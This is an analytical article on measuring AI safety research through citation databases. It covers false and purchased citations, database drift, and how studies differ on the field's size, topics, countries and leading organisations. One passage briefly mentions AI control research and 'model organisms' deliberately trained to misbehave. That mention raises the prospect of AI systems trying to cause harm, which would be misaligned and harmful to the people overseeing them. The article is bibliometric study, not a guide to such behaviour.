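The close match between Google Scholar and Web of Science does not prove that their counts are accurate either. The bibliometrician Lokman Meho checked the references of the papers that Scopus listed as citing the article and found that fewer than 250 cited it, so more than 80% of the Scopus citations were false. Google Scholar's list also contained false citations, including the second paper on its first page. Some genuine citations may come from documents outside Scopus, but there would have to be more than 330 of them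 for a count of 580 to be correct.

An AI safety paper in one of these journals has probably lost a few citations, unless it is article 1. If a ranking includes such papers, it helps to look up the article number of each highly cited one. An article number of 1 is a warning sign, as is a list of citing papers from unrelated fields.

### Checking citations by hand

The only way to be sure that a listed citation is real is to open the citing document. For a work with hundreds of citations, a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate:

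1. Download the full list of citing documents and draw a random sample. The first page of results is a poor sample because databases usually put the most relevant or most cited papers first.
2. Search each document's bibliography for the work's title, first author and arXiv number.
3. Record whether the document cites the work, cites another version of it, cites something else or has no such reference. Keep documents that won't open in a separate group.
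4. For genuine references, check whether the main text mentions the work.

If 8 of 100 sampled citations are false, the true share is probably between about 4% and 15%. A work with 1,000 listed citations would then have about 850 to 960 real ones. Another work with 900 listed citations could rank above it if few of those were false.

Extra citations from preprint servers are worth checking. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a 2025 conference submission with 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. A researcher opened every arXiv paper on the list and found that none cited the submission. He also found 15 fake papers on SSRN that did cite it.

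Software can speed up these checks, but its warnings need checking too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes a program that searches AI surveys for references to non-existent papers. It flagged 939 of 5,514 references, or 17%. But 78.5% of the flags came from errors in reading the reference, and another 16.4% came from DOIs that led to dead pages. The remaining 5.1%, about 48 references, were in the group that most resembled invented papers.

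### Bought citations

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues showed in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) that people can buy false citations. They generated 20 papers with a language model, listed an invented researcher as an author and created a Google Scholar profile for that name. They paid a company to raise the profile's citation count, and 50 citations arrived within weeks. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, so a database could fail to merge the two versions.

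They also examined five real authors with suspicious profiles, comparing each with an author of similar age, field and output. The suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar in their peak year, compared with 43% fewer for the other authors. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one suspicious author. They checked 50 papers that cited the suspicious authors and found that 18 didn't mention any of the cited author's works in the main text.

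This is conclusive evidence that manipulation is possible, but not of how common it is, because Ibrahim and colleagues picked the five authors for their odd profiles. A large gap between Google Scholar and Scopus also isn't a good warning sign of manipulation in AI safety, because Scopus doesn't count citations from preprints. An honest safety researcher could easily have a gap of more than 43%.

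Their other measure, the c²-index, suits safety research better. It is the largest number n for which n papers each cite at least n of the author's works. An author with an index of 3, for example, is cited by three papers that each cite at least three of their works. Among scientists with 100 or more citations in Microsoft's old database, 99% had an index of 12 or less, while the suspicious authors had between 23 and 45 in Google Scholar. Some honest researchers also score highly because other papers often cite many of their works, so a high score is a reason to read the citing papers.

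Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, saw no sign that Google had acted on the problem 15 years after a fictitious author became one of the most cited scientists on the platform. Other databases can be manipulated too. According to Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023), one researcher gained 1,564 citations from references that publishers had registered but were not in the articles. Comparing the registered references with the published article is the only way to find them.

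There is no evidence that bought citations have affected any well-known safety paper. They are more likely to matter further down a ranking, where 50 extra citations can move a work many places. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, reports that sellers now offer citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50.

### How counts change between two dates

A ranking can also change because the database has changed. The 24% rise in one institution's OpenAlex citations between November 2025 and May 2026, for example, combined gains with losses. According to *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, OpenAlex gained 87,398 citation links and lost 15,425:

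305,670 + 87,398 − 15,425 = 377,643

The 15,425 lost items appear to be citations, although Yan Han, the University of Arizona librarian who compared the data, described them as works. The university had only 7,951 works in the November data, and the sum matches the May total exactly if the items are citations. About 5% of the original citations had therefore disappeared in six months. Han recovered 2,387 of the missing items by requesting their identifiers directly, so some of the losses may have come from how he collected the data rather than from deletions by OpenAlex.

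The growth is also hard to interpret. Han suggested that OpenAlex was still adding recent publications. Christos Petrou replied that OpenAlex's records for leading publishers' journals are usually almost complete after about two months. He thought OpenAlex had more likely added other kinds of work or improved its links between papers and institutions.

A researcher can separate new citations from changes to the database by fixing a cut-off date for the citing papers. If both counts include only citing papers published by the end of 2024, any difference must come from records that the database added, deleted, merged or redated. Tau between the two rankings then shows how much these changes affect the order.

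A researcher can tell which citations a database has added or removed only if they saved the list of citing documents. If they saved only a total of 500, they couldn't tell from a later total of 520 that the database had removed 40 citations and added 60 others. The list should include titles and publication dates as well as identifiers, because identifiers can change when a database merges records.

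### What to report

A published ranking should include enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The examples in this table come from an invented study of 60 safety works.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Databases | OpenAlex, with the expansion corpus included, and Google Scholar |
| Dates | Counts from 1–2 December 2026; citing papers published by 31 December 2025 |
| Version rule | Preprint, conference and journal versions merged unless the journal article adds major new results; versions of citing papers also merged |
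| Venue rule | Venues from official conference lists; workshop papers kept separate from the main conference |
| Exclusions | Citations between versions of the same work removed; four web reports absent from OpenAlex treated as missing |
| False citations | 100 citing papers checked for each of the top five works, with the error rate for each |
| Agreement | Tau of 0.78 for the 56 works in both databases; eight works in both top tens |

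The study should also publish the counts from each database beside the ranking. Averaging them would hide the differences, and the average would depend mostly on Google Scholar because its counts are usually larger. If eight works are in both top tens, the study can report that their inclusion doesn't depend on the choice of database, but that the last two places do. If the databases rank different works first, the study should name both.

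## What published studies of AI safety owe to their data sources

Azmi and colleagues studied 608 Scopus documents on AI safety, which had 3,971 citations in total. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone has more citations than that in Google Scholar, but it has no citation count in Scopus. Other teams have measured the field using other sources, and their results differ on how large it is, who leads it and which works are most influential.

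### How the studies chose their papers

The earliest quantitative study of the field, from 2020, found that research had increased significantly since 2015 but that very little of it proposed concrete AI policies. It named value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values, as the most important long-term topic. The study is now mainly of historical interest because most safety papers are more recent.

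*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. The map's sources included Web of Science, arXiv and a large Chinese index. Toner and Acharya looked for three kinds of research: robustness (reliable behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how models work internally) and reward learning (inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback).

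They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used safety keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and sampling abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers. Their estimates of each cluster's relevant share imply about 12,700 safety papers, or 12,400 using the lower figures their appendix gives for two clusters. They called the work exploratory and thought many other safety papers were probably scattered across the clusters they had excluded.

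CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later trained a classifier to identify individual safety articles. It published two analyses, *The state of global AI safety research* in 2024 and *Still a drop in the bucket* in 2025. ETO defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. This definition includes research on explainability and unwanted bias.

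According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop the classifier. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them using the same definition and agreed 75% of the time. In testing, 73% of the articles the classifier tagged were about safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares five companies with six American universities. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, then used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability.

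Two projects drew on conference papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used 216 keywords and a language model to filter 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. A public tracker ran a language model on the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019.

*What holds AI safety together?* draws on 200 papers that students chose by hand. They started from landmark papers, followed social media and forums, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists.

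| Study | Source | Papers selected | Years | Main omissions |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | CSET's citation clusters | 15,197 | To 2021 | Safety papers in other clusters |
| ETO, second analysis | CSET's merged data | About 45,000 | 2018–2023 | Articles published only in Chinese; research its sources lack |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | 608 | 1995–June 2025 | Preprints; papers without the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
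| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | OpenAlex and two company websites | 1,178 | 2020–March 2025 | All other organisations; Meta's website |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 6,442 on safety or ethics | 2020–2025 | Journals, preprints and company reports |
| Conference tracker | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2,328 | 2019–2026 | Workshops, preprints and web reports |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Hand-picked list | 200 | 2015–2025 | Work outside the accepted canon |

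### How large the field is

For 2018 to 2023, Azmi and colleagues found 266 documents and ETO found about 45,000, roughly 170 times as many. The main cause is the selection rule, because a paper on fooling an image classifier counts as safety research for ETO but may never use the phrase "AI safety". The choice of database can't explain most of the gap. Even if Scopus held only a tenth of ETO's articles, a search that found them all would have returned 4,500.

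The classifier's mistakes have a fairly small effect on ETO's total, because the false hits and the missed articles partly cancel out. If the error rates from testing apply to the whole dataset, the true number of articles under ETO's definition is about 41,000 (45,000 × 0.73 / 0.80). A narrower definition could give a far smaller number.

Estimates of safety's share of AI research depend on the research that it is compared with:

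| Study | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---:|
| Toner and Acharya | All papers in AI clusters | Under 1% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | All AI articles | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | All papers at twelve conferences | 3.4%, including papers on both safety and ethics |
| Conference tracker, 2020–2025 | All papers at three conferences | 3.2% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers by eleven organisations | 12% |

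The first two figures differ mainly because ETO counted many more kinds of research. The 12% is based on a small group of organisations that do a lot of safety work and a definition that includes general reliability, so it is a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

The studies show that the field has grown quickly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found increasing growth since 2016, and the Scopus study counted 19 documents in 2018 and 198 in 2024. Because these sources are so different, their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

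ETO's analyses and the tracker seem to differ on whether safety research has grown faster than the rest of AI research. ETO put safety's share of AI research at about 2% in both analyses, while the share in the tracker rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Much of this difference comes from the periods covered, since the tracker's share was only 1.5% in 2023, the last year in ETO's second analysis. The country figures on ETO's pages for AI safety and for all AI research now imply a share of about 3% for 2019 to 2024.

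### Which topics lead

Robustness was the largest of Toner and Acharya's three areas, with 6,154 papers, followed by interpretability with 5,004 and reward learning with 4,039. One cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. In the tracker, interpretability has the most papers, with 657, compared with 457 for alignment training and 298 for adversarial robustness.

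This looks like a real change over time. Adversarial robustness was also the tracker's largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The two sources agree about the years around 2021, even though one used citation clusters and the other conference papers.

Some of the other differences come from how AI safety is defined. ETO's prominent clusters included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, but the tracker categorizes fairness separately from safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities had far more influence on ethics and bias. It searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so it would have missed much of the older work on image classifiers.

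The same study found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses or problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. It identified these papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a paper on flattery by chatbots that used none of the chosen words. The true share could therefore be higher.

The phrase search in Scopus favoured works that discuss AI safety as a subject. It returned 12 articles from the journal *Philosophical Studies* but only 8 papers from *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, the series that includes ICML. These counts don't show that philosophers write more safety papers than machine learning researchers.

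Some topics barely appear in a conference sample. The tracker has only nine papers on AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they try to, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Researchers may publish this work mainly on arXiv and company websites. But the tracker also gives each paper only one topic, so some control papers may be listed under monitoring or oversight. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

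### Why the American share fell

ETO's first analysis found that 58% of top-cited safety articles had American authors, and its second found 44%. "Top-cited" means the 10% of articles with the most citations in each publication year. The table adds ETO's latest figures, published in 2026.

| Years covered | US share of all safety articles | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited | Europe's share of top-cited |
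|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 30% | 16% | Not given |

The first two periods share five of their six years. If the data for those years had stayed the same, replacing 2017 with 2023 would have caused the whole fall from 58% to 44%.

That is very hard to believe. The top tenth contained about 3,000 articles in the first analysis, 1,740 of them with American authors, and about 4,500 in the second, 1,980 of them with American authors. Going by ETO's growth figures, 2017 contributed about 220 top-cited articles, so 2023 would have had to contribute about 1,720. Even if all the 2017 articles that dropped out had American authors, at most about 460 of the 2023 articles, or 27%, could have had them. The American share would have had to fall from an average of 58% to 27% or less in a single year.

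ETO's records for the shared years therefore probably changed too. The change log in its documentation doesn't show how. It lists new data sources in November 2023, before the first analysis, and in October 2025, after the second. The only change listed between them is the addition of new subjects in December 2024. But ETO adds records for earlier years every week without listing these additions as major changes.

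Missing affiliations could have lowered the American share, since ETO warns that some articles have no country information. If the gaps had affected every country equally, though, China's share of top-cited articles would have fallen from 20% to about 15%, but it fell only to 18%. Either American papers were more likely to lack this information, or authors from other countries wrote more of the top-cited articles relative to American authors.

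ETO called its numbers "fuzzy estimates" and said that American authors had dropped a couple of percentage points relative to European ones, which might not be meaningful. But in the published figures, the American lead over Europe among top-cited articles shrank much more, from 43 points to 27. ETO may have compared the new figures with a revised version of the old ones, but it doesn't say so.

There is clearer evidence that a data change contributed to the latest fall, from 44% to 30%. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for identifying authors' organisations and countries. ETO also removed Web of Science, losing about 7% of its publications. It found this loss was spread fairly evenly across regions and fields, but said the corrected affiliations had lowered some publication counts.

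The American safety count seems to be one of them. The second analysis implies about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, while ETO now gives 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The count should have risen when 2024 replaced 2018, because American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024. Removing 7% of the earlier articles would still have left about 12,600, so the new affiliations probably account for much of the remaining drop.

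A similar fall appears across AI research. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 36% of top-cited AI articles for 2017 to 2022 had American authors, and ETO now gives 24% for 2019 to 2024, a drop of a third. If the safety figure had fallen by the same proportion, it would be about 39% rather than 30%. Most of the decline in safety therefore isn't specific to safety, though it could still be partly real.

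The best evidence of a real shift comes from growth rates within the latest data, because changes between versions can't affect them. From 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles grew 66% in the United States, 119% in the United Kingdom, 139% in Germany and 365% in China. The American share of all safety articles has almost certainly fallen. ETO would have to recalculate the earlier periods with its current data to show how much of the fall among top-cited articles is real.

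The United States comes first in every study that ranks countries, but the order below it varies. In the Scopus study, the United Kingdom has 19% of documents and China has 8%, whereas in ETO's current data the United Kingdom has 4% of safety articles and China has 12%. British authors may be more likely to use the phrase "AI safety", in which case the selection rule would be the main cause of the difference. This explanation fits Toner and Acharya's finding that China was strongest in robustness, since papers on that topic often don't use the phrase.

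### Organisations and the missing laboratories

| Study | Measure | Leading organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | Documents | University of Louisville and University of Oxford, 25 each |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Articles | Carnegie Mellon, 646; Tsinghua, 588 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Citations to safety papers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Conference tracker | Papers with at least one affiliated author | Google DeepMind, 107; OpenAI, 74; Anthropic, 51 |
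| *What holds AI safety together?* | Papers | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind |

Louisville's rank depends largely on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there who has 25 documents in the Scopus study, the same number as the whole university. In a sample of 608 documents, one productive author can put an institution at the top.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among ETO's ten most productive companies. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted in 2024 that OpenAI wasn't a major contributor in the first analysis either. The two companies could simply publish too few papers to make the list. Baidu, in tenth place, has 76 articles, more than the tracker found for OpenAI or Anthropic at the three conferences. ETO's sources may also lack some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work, but the companies' absence from the table doesn't show that.

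Paper counts also depend on which organisation gets credit for each paper. The tracker's second ranking credits each paper only to the organisation that seems to have led it. In that ranking, MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, comes first with 48 papers, and Google DeepMind falls to third with 42. The tracker's creators warn that their rules favoured organisations that aren't companies, such as MATS.

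Anthropic publishes some research only on its website, which partly explains why *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to add company websites as a source. But according to the study, OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, and Anthropic's researchers post many papers on arXiv. The study searched for organisations by ROR identifier, so it would have missed any paper that OpenAlex held but hadn't linked to Anthropic. Searching OpenAlex by title for a few of Anthropic's papers would show whether they were more often absent or unlinked.

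Adding the websites made the comparison uneven in a different way, because the study counted every research post on OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites as generative AI research but counted papers from universities and other companies only if they contained one of its search terms. It didn't collect papers from Meta's site, and acknowledges that this omission probably understates the companies' influence.

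Even so, its main finding about citations is fairly secure. Each of the three companies had far more safety citations than any of the six universities, and adding OpenAI's missing paper on following instructions would widen the gap. The study used Google Scholar citation counts, and the companies' lead could have been much smaller with Scopus counts. The finding also doesn't extend to universities outside the six, such as Oxford or Tsinghua.

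A sample of conference papers includes a laboratory's paper only if its authors submitted it and reviewers accepted it, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Towards Monosemanticity" would both be missing. Such a sample can make companies look less productive than universities, whose researchers have more reason to seek formal publication.

Roytburg and Miller give three reasons for leaving out arXiv. The first, that preprints haven't been through peer review, is sound for a study of peer-reviewed research. The second, that many preprints would duplicate conference papers, is weaker because merging versions removes most duplicates. The third is that they had no practical way to find all the relevant preprints without following links between authors, which would bias a study of those links. This is also doubtful, since they could have applied their keywords and language model to arXiv's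 computer science papers.

The researchers acknowledge that their data omit important journal articles, workshop papers, company reports and preprints. These omissions affect their network analysis more, because it includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. A company researcher with one conference paper and ten arXiv papers would not appear in it.

### Whether safety researchers form one community

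Roytburg and Miller conclude that safety and ethics researchers work largely apart, reporting that 83% of collaborations link authors in the same group. *What holds AI safety together?* found that more than 95% of the authors it studied belonged to a single connected network. Both results can be true, because a connected network can still have distinct clusters. The two studies also examined different people, since the second study's hand-picked list wasn't designed to cover AI ethics.

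Part of the separation that Roytburg and Miller found follows from their labels. They call a paper "pure safety" if it matches only safety keywords, and they label authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written any paper in the sample together, because that paper would have changed at least one of their labels. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks with shuffled labels or rearranged links, but neither comparison reproduces this effect. The divide may be real, but the 83% figure probably overstates it.

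In the hand-picked network, universities were at the centre, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more insular despite publishing the most papers. A reader pointed out that universities could look more central than they are because programmes such as MATS borrow mentors from companies and universities. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample contained.

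The students agreed that this could be a problem and planned to check it. They had avoided keywords because they feared they would distort the results in such a fragmented field. Their list reflects what practitioners regard as the canon, so it is reasonable for studying prominent researchers, but not for estimating how often all safety researchers collaborate.

### Which works are most cited

Only two of the studies identify the most cited works in any detail, and their lists have little in common. In Toner and Acharya's study, the most cited robustness papers were "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014) and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), which had more than 6,000 citations. The most cited interpretability paper was a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus on image-recognition networks. In reward learning, it was a 2009 survey of how robots learn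 from demonstrations, although Toner and Acharya doubted that much of the work in that area was motivated by safety.

The most cited works in the Scopus study include "Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits". The selection rule excludes Zeiler and Fergus's paper because its title and abstract don't mention AI safety, even though Springer published it in *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, the study's most common source.

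"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is missing from the Scopus list because it is a preprint, even though its title contains the search phrase. In their account of the field's history, Azmi and colleagues cite a 2016 work by Amodei and colleagues that is almost certainly this one.

CSET's data did include "Concrete Problems", but outside the eight safety clusters, in a ninth cluster on AI risks and the future of AI. Toner and Acharya described this cluster separately because it wasn't mainly technical. "Concrete Problems" was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near*, a popular book that predicts machines will surpass human intelligence within decades. ETO's definition could also exclude "Concrete Problems", because the paper is a research agenda and the definition normally leaves those out.
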